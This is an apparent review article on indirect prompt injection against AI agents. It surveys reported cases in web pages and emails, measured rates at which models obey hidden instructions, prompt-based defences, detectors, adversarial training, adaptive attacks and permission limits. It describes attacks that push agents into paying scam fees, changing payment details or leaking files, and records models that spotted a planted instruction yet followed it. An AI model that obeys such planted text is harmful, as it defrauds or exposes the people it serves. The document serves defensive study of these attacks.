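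The page's code contained 24 separate injection attempts, so if a filter removed some of them, another might still get through. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for writing or hiding payloads across the pages it examined. It rated each attack's severity by the attacker's apparent goal, because defenders rarely see which attacks work. A one-line comment telling AI agents to delete their database is rated "critical", while an advert for glasses is rated "high". The ratings describe how bad the result could be if an agent with the right permissions obeyed, not how likely that is. The advert seems the more serious attempt because it promoted a scam.

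In late April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which sorts the cases by apparent intent, including payment fraud, theft of access keys and deletion of files. One case was the same $5,000 PayPal page that Unit 42 had described the month before.

Several of the other cases look more like jokes or puzzles. The supposed key theft includes the word "flag", the usual name for the answer in a hacking contest. Another payload contains a request for a poem about corn. The payload Sewani considers most technically sophisticated is under a developer's label that includes the words "AI funnies". Sewani suggests the label was cover in case someone inspected the code, but a joke is the simpler explanation.

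Sewani doesn't report testing any of the ten injections on an agent, but a Forcepoint promotional page calls them "working attacks". Freestone (2026) likewise wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that Google and Forcepoint had reported injections "being executed against production AI systems", though both had found injection text on websites. Help Net Security more carefully noted in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

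Barracuda's findings from October 2026 matter more for inbox agents. According to Mascellino, the phishing email the company analysed looked like internal correspondence. Its sender and recipient were the same mailbox, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past sender-based filters.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the AI assistant to add an urgent task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would send money to the attacker. The attack would need only an assistant that can summarise, because the employee would make the transfer.

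Barracuda didn't report that any assistant had followed the hidden instructions. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) adds that the hidden text may not reach the model. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts hidden in ordinary-looking emails more than a year earlier.

### Do models obey what they find?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested whether real injections work, using 100 with different wordings. Thirteen models received the pages containing them in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and every summary was checked by hand. Small open models followed the injections in 50 of 1,200 runs (4.2%), and commercial models with private weights did so in 5 of 800 (0.6%).

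Models obeyed injected instructions 3.9% of the time when the software had reduced the page to plain text, but only 0.2% when they received the server's full response. The team attributes the difference to plain text removing clues, such as code showing that the site had hidden the instruction from human readers. But about a quarter of the runs with full responses ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model, so the low rate partly reflects models' inability to do the task at all.

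Recognising an injection didn't always stop the model from following it. In six runs it pointed out the planted instruction and complied anyway, in one case by switching to German.

Combining these results gives a rough idea of the risk from ordinary browsing. If an agent read a million pages chosen at random from the crawl, it would encounter about

1,000,000 × 9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages with an injection

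and at an average rate of 1.6% it would obey

8 × 0.016 ≈ 0.13 of them.

At that rate, it would obey one injection for every eight million pages, and the result would probably be a page of nonsense. But agents don't read pages at random. The team found higher rates among job listings and shopping sites, and an agent that screens job applications or adverts constantly reads text from people who could gain by manipulating it. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show whether an agent with tools would carry out a more serious instruction.

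In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), Zscaler, another security company, tested agents with tools on two live scams. The first is a website posing as documentation for programming software. Its owner filled the site's code with search terms so that agents looking for the software would find the site. Hidden text presents a $3 licence as the fix for an error, and anyone who pays in cryptocurrency receives a fake key.

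Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest attack success rate in Gray Swan's competition.

Four out of 26 is a worrying result for a live scam, but the hidden text may not have caused the payments. The visible page also asks human visitors to pay for a key, so an agent might have paid without the hidden text, and Zscaler doesn't report testing the page without it. Zscaler also doesn't state how many times it ran each model. If it ran each one once, a model that pays one time in five had an 80% chance of passing.

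The second scam site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contains hidden text that presents it as the official site. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites they trusted. None chose the fake when they could also see the real site. When the real site was absent, GPT-5.4 trusted the fake if it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it if it appeared alone.

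Only one model failed in each of those two situations, and a link to the real site prevented the mistake. Zscaler had also removed the agent's payment tools, so the test measured the models' judgement rather than any action.

Zscaler says the two tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the agent was Zscaler's own and no real money was at risk. The tests are good evidence that some models would obey injected instructions, but they aren't evidence that any agent outside the tests has done so.

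Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, also from Forcepoint, reports a laboratory experiment in which hidden text in emails took over a summariser with no protection. This makes Barracuda's invoice attack plausible, but commercial assistants usually have some defences.

### Has anyone lost money?

The cryptocurrency wallet in the fake software scam is the closest thing to evidence that an injection led to a payment. The site requested about 0.0012 ether, but the payments the wallet had received were larger. Zscaler suggests that the owner may have used the wallet in earlier attacks.

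The wallet's transactions can't show whether any agents in the wild paid. The site also accepted card payments, which wouldn't appear in the wallet, and it targets human programmers as well as agents, so even a payment for exactly the right amount could have come from either. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes payments only by agents in Zscaler's sandbox, although its headline suggests that agents in the wild had paid.

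Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that he suspects attackers keep payments between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' typical spending limits. If so, victims might never notice the loss, or might mistake it for a normal software fee.

Other harms would be even harder to notice. An employee who pays a fraudulent invoice may not know that the assistant's summary prompted the payment, and a company that approves a scam advert may blame its ordinary review process. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know at once that they have been attacked. It is still some evidence, because many researchers and security companies are looking for a first clear case and would have good reason to publish it.

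### Are toolkits behind these cases?

There is some evidence that people reuse or automate their injections, but little that they use the toolkits on sale. Proofpoint found injection generators on criminal forums, but none of these studies links a website or an email to one of those generators.

The most common argument that attackers share tools is that many injections repeat the same wording. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 54 templates covered 95% of the injections. The researchers write that their data "does not show coordination", and there are more ordinary explanations for the repetition than mass production.

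One explanation for the similarity between injections is that a site often repeats the same line on all its pages. Of the ten templates that appeared on the most pages, four each came from a single host. Another is that the team searched for known phrases, so the injections they found were bound to resemble each other. The best-known phrases have also circulated for years in jokes and articles, and anyone can copy them.

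One template does suggest shared software, because it appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always on a single page. But its instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text endlessly would annoy a company scraping the site without making a criminal any money. A copied server setting could explain the template's spread.

Sewani says that templates shared across several websites "suggest organized tooling", but this claim rests mainly on one of the ten cases, and the post doesn't show the same text on other sites. Sewani also suggests that attackers use this payload to find vulnerable AI systems before sending something worse, but gives no evidence of a follow-up attack.

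Zscaler traced the fake software site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each of which led to a similar website, with themes including restaurant bookings, visa applications and image rights. One of the sites was a running-shoe shop that Unit 42 had listed in March as a separate case. Because the sites share an account, one person or group probably made all ten and reused the method.

That is evidence of a campaign, but not of a product that others can buy. The operator could have written one site and adapted it nine times. The varied themes and small sums would also fit someone testing which stories deceive agents.

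Some of the material also looks machine-written. According to SC Media, the payment code on the fake software site has detailed comments on every step, including generating the fake key, which is typical of AI-generated code. On the scam page for glasses, the author labelled the injection attempts by layer and method, as a generator might. But a general-purpose chatbot could have produced either, so neither is evidence of a specialised toolkit.

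A long promotional prompt found by Google is the clearest sign of a dedicated tool, as it seemed to come from an automated search-marketing suite. Microsoft similarly traced buttons that plant memories in AI assistants to freely available packages.

### Why the counts disagree

| Observer | Where it looked | Total it reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot and two server search engines | 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts |
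| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | None, only categories and a 32% rise |
| Unit 42 | Web pages in its own security data | None, only percentages and 12 examples |
| Sewani | Public websites that Forcepoint monitors | Ten cases |
| Zscaler | Malicious websites | Two campaigns |

"In the wild" can mean any of these places, and results vary with the place studied. Unit 42 found that visible text accounted for 37.8% of the delivery methods in its data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that only 236 of 15,387 injections (1.5%) were visible. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team collected. More than half of the second study's injections were in server headers, technical information that a browser receives but never displays.

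Prevalence figures also depend on what is counted. One Common Crawl search found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. The host count is the best guide to how many site operators are involved, while the page count is a better guide to how often an agent might encounter an injection.

Adding up the cases in the three reports would also be a mistake. The PayPal page and the running-shoe shop each appear in two of them, so two attempts at payment fraud would be counted twice.

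Hidden text isn't always an injection. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reported more than a million phishing emails with hidden text. The text was filler meant to confuse spam filters and contained no instructions for an agent. Counting those emails as prompt injections would greatly exaggerate the problem.

Most of these observers also sell protection, and Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler use their posts to explain how their own products help. The websites they describe are real, so their commercial interest mainly affects their wording. Unit 42, for example, calls injection "actively weaponized" but knows of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer.

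Google's incentives are more mixed, since it sells an AI assistant and doesn't want to frighten its users. The independent team had no product to promote and published both its totals and its success rates.

None of these observers can see what happens inside other people's agents. The companies that run the agents could use their logs to determine how often an agent read a planted instruction and what it did next. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published those figures, readers would learn more about actual abuse than they would from another scan of the web.

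## How well do warnings, training and detectors protect a model?

Warnings, training and detectors stop most attacks written in advance, but they do less well against an attacker who can keep trying. In tests by Ying and colleagues, adding a defence to an agent's prompt cut successful injections from 19 in 315 to as few as one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, after training on indirect injections, the model resisted 99.79% of them in the company's own tests. But VentureBeat reported that attackers who had 200 tries at Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer got through 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

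These defences all try to keep the model from obeying a payload, but they don't limit what the agent can do if it obeys anyway.

### Warnings and markers in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change what it reads. For the inbox agent, the harness could mark the start and end of the stranger's email and tell the model in the prompt to treat anything between the markers as material to work on, not as orders. Markers made of random characters are harder to fake because the attacker can't guess them. Spotlighting, in its original form, can also alter the untrusted text throughout, for example by putting a special character between words, as a constant reminder to the model of where the text came from.

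Other defences leave the email unchanged and add guidance to the prompt. The prompt can include a warning that retrieved content may contain instructions, along with examples of injections and the right response to each. It can also rank the developer first, the user second and retrieved content last. In a "sandwich", the harness repeats the user's request after the email so that the attacker's text doesn't come last.

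Retokenisation splits words into unusual tokens. It makes most sense as a defence against the gibberish found by searches that use a model's internals, because that gibberish depends on exact tokens. There is less reason to expect it to stop an attack written in ordinary prose.

pikit includes nine defences of this kind. Ying and colleagues tested each one on the same nine combinations of attack, carrier and form, with 35 test cases per combination. Without a defence, 19 of the 315 attempts succeeded.

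| Defence | What it changes | Successes with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning with examples | Adds sample injections and the right response | 1 of 315 |
| Instruction ranking | States that retrieved content ranks last | 1 of 315 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 3 of 314 |
| Self-reminder | Reminds the model of its proper role | 4 of 314 |
| Plain warning | Tells the model to keep to the user's request | 6 of 315 |
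| Delimiters | Puts a fixed boundary around the untrusted text | 6 of 315 |
| Retokenisation | Breaks up the words | 7 of 315 |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request afterwards | 10 of 315 |
| Random enclosure | Puts a random boundary around the untrusted text | 10 of 314 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that telling the model which instructions take priority works better than putting boundaries around the content. That would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models pay more attention to how a text sounds than to its marker. But Ying and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion, because spotlighting, which marks the text, came third, and plain delimiters did exactly as well as a plain warning.

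Small differences in the table mean little. The difference between one success and three could easily be luck, and so could the fall from 19 to ten. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 19 to one.

### How far to trust the 71.8%

Pooling all nine defences gives the experiment's headline result. The success rate fell from 6.00% to 1.69%, and the counts behind those rates are 170 successes without a defence and 48 with one:

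(170 − 48) ÷ 170 ≈ 71.8%

The total of 170 undefended successes makes the experiment look larger than it was. The undefended count is 19 in eight of the nine comparisons and 18 in the other, where one run is missing, so the team evidently compared every defence with the same undefended runs. The total therefore counts those 19 successes about nine times. The pooled result also averages good and bad defences, so it doesn't show how much protection a developer would get from a good one.

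The choice of attacks may exaggerate the fall. The team picked the nine combinations that had done best in an earlier screening, and top performers usually owe part of their score to luck. As an extreme case, suppose all 416 combinations in the full grid had a true success rate of 1%. With 35 test cases each, the nine luckiest would still show about 20 successes in 315, or 6%. Running those nine again with no defence would give about three.

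This is a problem only if the 19 undefended successes came from the screening itself. If the team reran the nine combinations before adding defences, lucky results in the screening would not have inflated that count. It is unclear from the paper whether they did, but a second undefended run would show whether the count was inflated.

Luck probably can't explain everything, though. Two of the defences let through ten attacks each, about three times what a true 1% rate would produce. Unless those defences made the agent easier to hijack, the real undefended rate was probably around 3% or higher. If so, the two best defences cut successful attacks from about ten to just one. That is a smaller drop than from 19 to one, but still well worth a few extra lines of prompt.

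The other limits are harder to quantify. The attacks were all static, and the one model tested resisted 94% of them even without a defence. A model that resisted fewer attacks might gain more from a warning, or it might ignore the warning too.

The paper also does not report how often the agent finished the user's task, so a warning that made the agent suspicious of every file would score very well.

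### Screening content before the model reads it

When a detector flags content on its way to the model, the harness can remove it, stop the task or ask the user. Simple detectors apply fixed rules, while others are language models or classifiers trained on examples.

Ying and colleagues tested three simple detectors on 315 files with a payload and 315 without. None raised a false alarm. The first, which searches for known phrases, caught no payloads. The second, which flags content longer than 2,000 characters, caught 35 (11.11%), and the third, which flags repetitive text, caught 56 (17.78%). Even if the last two never caught the same file, together they would have missed more than two-thirds of the payloads.

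The length detector raised no false alarms because none of the 315 harmless test files exceeded its limit of 2,000 characters. That is roughly 350 words, so the detector would flag most news articles and many work emails. It caught 35 payloads, which is also the number of test cases in one combination, so it may have spotted only one kind of long attack.

Classifiers and language models do better. VentureBeat cites results in which two guards from Meta, the classifier PromptGuard 2 and the auditor AlignmentCheck, together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Those figures don't show how many harmless documents the guards would have blocked, which a developer needs to know to judge whether they are usable.

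False alarms matter so much because injections are rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found one on about one web page in 124,000. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, it will raise

124,000 × 0.01 = 1,240 false alarms

for each page that really contains an injection. A detector a hundred times more accurate would still raise about 12. And a result of no false alarms in 315 harmless files, like pikit's, is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

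The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. A research agent that silently skips one web page in a hundred will rarely miss anything important. An agent that handles invoices can't drop one in a hundred, and if it asks an employee about each flag instead, the employee will soon click "allow" out of habit. A larger share of flags are correct where injections are more common, such as in job applications.

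Correct alarms can also cause problems. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that tools like PromptGuard discard the whole email. If a supplier's genuine message quotes an infected one, the detector stops the attack, but the agent also loses the supplier's message and can't complete the user's task.

Attackers can also get past detectors, as the EchoLeak email and some of the newly generated attacks in *AutoDojo* did.

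Adding a detector to a model that already resists most injections ought to multiply the protection. Suppose a model obeys 2% of payloads and a detector misses 20% of them:

0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%

This holds only if the two fail independently, which seems unlikely. Hofer and colleagues found that the injections that worked on GPT-5 tended to resemble ordinary content, and such injections will probably evade a detector too.

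### How training on attacks works

Companies that make models can train them to resist injections. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer runs automated attacks on the agent in a simulation, collects the ones that succeed and adjusts the model's weights so that it resists them. Much of the attacking is automated because people can't write enough injections by hand.

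An agent has to learn to ignore an injected instruction in an email while still using the rest of the email. This is subtler than refusing a jailbreak, where the model can turn down the whole request.

Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions in several ways. In the simplest, they record what the model does with a clean email and train it to do the same when the email contains a payload. Another method shows the model a response that ignores the payload and one that follows it, and trains it to prefer the first. A third uses a "teacher" model, which is given the clean email, to correct the trained model's response to the email with the payload. Such methods can teach a model to prioritize instructions from the developer, then the user, then tools, without a reminder in the prompt.

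In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the whole task and gets a score at the end. He and colleagues write the usual score as

reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The agent earns a point only by doing its job and ignoring the payload. It gets zero for obeying the attacker, but also for ignoring the attacker and then giving up, so the score alone can't teach it which mistake it made.

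Both kinds of training made small models less useful. He and colleagues tested the trained models on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. Qwen3-4B completed 60 before training. It completed 48 or 52 after learning to copy recorded actions, depending on which set of attacks the team had used, and 53 or 59 after reinforcement learning.

Llama-3.1-8B's performance dropped much more, from 39 completed tasks to 15 or 16 after copying, and to 29 or 25 after reinforcement learning. Copying made Llama harder to hijack than reinforcement learning did, but the added protection doesn't justify losing more than half of the agent's usefulness. One likely cause of the drop is that the model learns to stop whenever a harmless document contains something phrased as a command, as recipes and instruction manuals do.

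### Why more attacks can give a weaker defence

The main finding from He and colleagues concerns which attacks to train on. They ran two published attack tools on the same 560 practice tasks. The first, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks against Qwen3-4B and produced 4,282 working injections. The second, introduced in *PISmith* (2026), succeeded on 68.75% and produced 7,132.

The team then trained models on each collection and tested them on 40 tasks from a different benchmark with three attacks they hadn't seen. One of the attacks was static, and the other two revised their injections over about 250 tries. For each model, the team reported the result of whichever attack did best:

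| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The models trained on PISmith's attacks were easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons, but most of the evidence is in the first row, because the other differences are only one or two tasks. The Llama comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, since the two tools' collections for that model were nearly equal (1,671 and 1,783).

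Zorz's report on the study opens with agents that "came out easier to hijack" after training on a larger dataset. The comparison is with agents trained on a smaller dataset, so it doesn't show that training did harm. The team had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B, so even the trained model that was hijacked 19 times had improved a great deal.

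The team's explanation is that PISmith's extra injections were mostly the same few attacks in new words. An attack tool is rewarded when its attacks succeed, so once it finds a trick that works, the reward encourages it to reuse that trick on the next task. Both tools include a check meant to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of such variants may teach a model to resist one trick but leave it open to the others.

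To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection worked, leaving out names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies and scored, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained attacks from outside the collection. If a tool kept finding new strategies, the score should have risen as the collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early rounds.

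This supports the idea that the later injections added little. It explains less well why PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's, because both tools got stuck. The score also relies on a language model to judge whether two attacks work the same way. He and colleagues present the lack of variety as only a likely cause.

PIPETTE trains both an attack tool and a defender. It gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy that isn't yet on the list. Its scores reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. When training the defender, PIPETTE has the agent check whether each action serves the user's request, and it gives feedback on individual steps as well as the final result. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, three more than the original model, so defensive training doesn't always make an agent less useful.

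Zorz reports that static attacks succeeded against PIPETTE's two small models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept revising their injections broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots on the three models tested this way. These are good results for small models, though they come from the team that built the defence.

A buyer can't conclude much just from a vendor's claim to have trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks. It would be more useful to know how many different kinds of attack the training included, and how the agent did against kinds that weren't in it.

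### What happens when the attacker adapts

He and colleagues point out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning it often means the attacker knows which defence is in place, while in security it means the attacker keeps interacting with the target and revising the attack. The strongest tests use attackers who know the defence and keep revising their attack against it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to a range of published defences, including added prompts, training and detectors, and broke most of them. Many of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. The developers may have reported their results honestly, but they had tested against attacks that predated the defence, which an attacker who can read the paper won't use.

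Later work has found the same gap. *PISmith* used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which reached a 95% success rate on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model on which every static attack had failed. The paper scores the trained attacker on both one try and ten, while each static attack got one, so extra tries may account for part of the difference, though not all of it if the static attacks never worked. The trained attacker also beat the static ones on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source.

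PIPETTE's results look better than this, with at most 10% of tasks broken, but its static and adaptive results aren't directly comparable. The static figure is an average over attempts, whereas the adaptive figure counts a task as broken if any of about 250 tries succeeded. The team's comparison of the two attack tools also used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to rewrite the injections. Hofer and colleagues found that replacing a weaker attacker with GPT-5 raised success rates several-fold, so a stronger attacker might well break more tasks here too.

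Static tests give a fair idea of how a model would cope with a criminal who emails one payload to thousands of strangers and can't revise it, as long as the tests include the payloads that criminals are using. But if enough money is at stake, a developer should assume that a defence will eventually face adaptive attacks.

### What the developers report about their own models

The large developers now publish prompt-injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results help track one company's progress but are hard to compare between companies, because each chooses its own tests.

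| Model | Test | What the rate covers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
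| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Indirect injections | Average per query | 0.21% |

The rows for Opus 4.6 show why a single number per model is misleading. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 78.6% when the model moved from a constrained coding task to a computer screen and the attacker got more tries. Safeguards helped, but attackers still succeeded more than half the time after 200 attempts. That is much less protection than the simple calculation implied by multiplying the effects of a model and a detector.

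Some tasks also appear to have been much harder to attack than others. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The rate reached only 78.6%, so every attempt must have failed in some scenarios. The test was probably also small, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If so, the measured benefit of the safeguards comes from a difference of only three scenarios.

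Anthropic's later models look far better. Digital Applied (2026) reports the 0.41% for Fable 5 from the model's system card, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 on the same coding test. The unit matters here. If 0.41% is an average over all attempts, it amounts to

0.0041 × 200 = 0.82 successes per scenario

which could mean that attackers broke most of the scenarios once or broke a few of them many times. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers ever broke, the model did much better than that. The first reading seems more likely, because a share that small would require a test with more than 240 scenarios.

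The Decoder reported that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, slightly below Mythos 5 (2.6%) and Fable 5 (2.8%). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so this is another case in which the more capable model wasn't more robust, though the gap is small.

The 0% for browsing is the most striking result, because a browser agent reads more text by strangers than almost any other kind of agent, and a year earlier researchers were hijacking such agents with text in a bug report. But The Decoder's headline went too far in suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browser agents. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, a clean result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. A fixed set of scenarios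 also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Anthropic has released newer models since then, so the July results describe an earlier generation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card from November, includes a section on prompt injection in agents.

OpenAI instead reports the share of attacks that the model resisted. GPT-6 Astra's score on indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra scored 99.99% on direct injections. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

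Indirect injections, the more relevant kind for agents, therefore still worked about 20 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in the previous generation, with failure rates that were low in chat and higher when the attack came through tools or outside content.

A weakness of OpenAI's test is that GPT-Red both helped train Astra and supplied the approach for the evaluation. A model can do well on such a test by learning the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of its test prompts from an attacker that hadn't produced any training data, which is a fairer check of whether the resistance carries over to other attackers. It describes no such split for its injection tests. OpenAI also had an outside tester, Gray Swan, test the model. According to OpenAI's card,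 the jailbreak tests left out the finished product's safeguards, so at least those results reflect the model's own resistance.

Astra is also the largest model in its family, and many businesses will run their agents on cheaper ones. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%, which means it failed about 20 times as often as Astra if OpenAI used the same test for both. Like Anthropic's July figures, these scores are no longer the latest, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November.

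No comparable injection rate seems to have been widely reported for Google's Gemini 4. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes protections ranging from training and safeguards during use to monitoring after launch. PromptArmor describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, another model in the family. If that's right, Carbon resists most public tests but not all. It would be a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attackers beat in every scenario of Gray Swan's competition. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that its attacks work where others fail, but it would have little reason to exaggerate how well Gemini resisted other attacks.

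## How far do checks on actions and limits on permissions contain an attack?

Limits on an agent's permissions can stop an attack even when the model obeys the payload, because ordinary software enforces them. They usually also make the agent less useful. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL, the strictest design, in AgentDojo. CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 35 of 92 ordinary tasks, compared with 53 without a defence. Two systems from 2026, AttriGuard and AgentSentry, check individual actions instead and cause fewer ordinary tasks to fail, but each failed against some attacks designed specifically to defeat it.

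To compare the measures, suppose an AI office assistant can read its user's mail and files, send mail and pay small invoices. The user asks it to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the company's salary spreadsheet to an outside address, and the model follows it.

### Removing the permission

An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need to open files or send anything. Without file access it has no spreadsheet to forward, and without the send tool it can't forward one. Security engineers call this least privilege, where each program gets only the access its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together, cites an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permission.

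But the job changes. An hour later the user may ask the assistant to send the same spreadsheet to the finance director, which requires both permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task. The assistant could then send mail during the second task but not the first.

David C recommends a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a stranger can't open the salary spreadsheet, so the assistant can't either while it is working on the stranger's message. Taken literally, the rule would lock the assistant out of its user's files after one unsolicited email, until it starts a fresh session.

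Letting the assistant read private data is also still risky after the send tool is removed. OpenAI points out that a person's approval of an outgoing message doesn't undo the agent's earlier reading of a sensitive record, and the data may leave by another permitted route. A developer who worries about the spreadsheet should therefore restrict access to the file as well as to the mail tool.

### Restricting recipients

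If the assistant has to send mail, the software around it can refuse any address that isn't on an approved list, which blocks the message to the stranger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same idea to the web, suggesting that an AI travel agent open only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, never ones it has constructed itself.

Such lists need maintenance, as Salesforce discovered when a domain it had approved for Agentforce turned out to have expired. Even with an up-to-date list, the assistant could still send the salary spreadsheet to a colleague who shouldn't see it, or to a genuine supplier whose mailbox an attacker has taken over. A list that covers only recipients can't prevent this, because whether a recipient is safe depends on the file.

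### Limiting amounts

A cap works best against harm that adds up. Suppose the stranger's message asks for payments instead of a file, and the assistant can pay at most $50 at a time and $100 a day. The loss can't exceed $100 a day, however many payments the assistant attempts. If only single payments were limited, twenty payments of $50 would cost $1,000.

The same reasoning applies to email. A limit of 20 messages an hour wouldn't protect the spreadsheet, since one message is enough to leak it, but it would slow the theft of a whole mailbox or the spread of a worm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits partly to disrupt this kind of malicious activity.

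Small thefts can stay below any useful spending cap. The agents in Zscaler's payment test had no spending limit, but a $3 licence fee would have passed a strict one. A cap also doesn't test whether a payment is part of the task. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and renews it. The vendor and the amount are permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

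### Asking the user

The software can also hold every outgoing message until the user approves it. The user asked for a summary, so a request to send the salary spreadsheet to a stranger should look wrong. The approval request has to show the actual recipient and attachment, because a hijacked agent could describe the message misleadingly.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a model that has just followed an injected instruction would also decide whether to consult the user.

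People may approve requests out of habit, and Meta concedes that a user might blindly confirm a warning. Neither Meta nor the agencies give a figure for how often this happens, so nobody can say from their advice how much protection approval adds. But it is easy to see why attention would fade. Suppose the user sends 40 messages a day through the assistant and one attack gets through to the approval stage each year:

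40 × 250 working days = 10,000 requests, of which one is harmful

If the assistant asks only before it sends a confidential file outside the company, the user may see one request a week, or about 50 a year. A harmful request is much easier to notice among 50 than among 10,000. Approval therefore works better alongside the other limits than in place of them, because those limits determine how often the assistant has to ask.

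### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned these choices into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted content.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The office assistant has all three. Its developer could remove the first by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, so that the stranger's message never reaches the model. The developer could remove the second by denying it access to real mail and files, but the assistant could then do little of its work. To remove the third, the developer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

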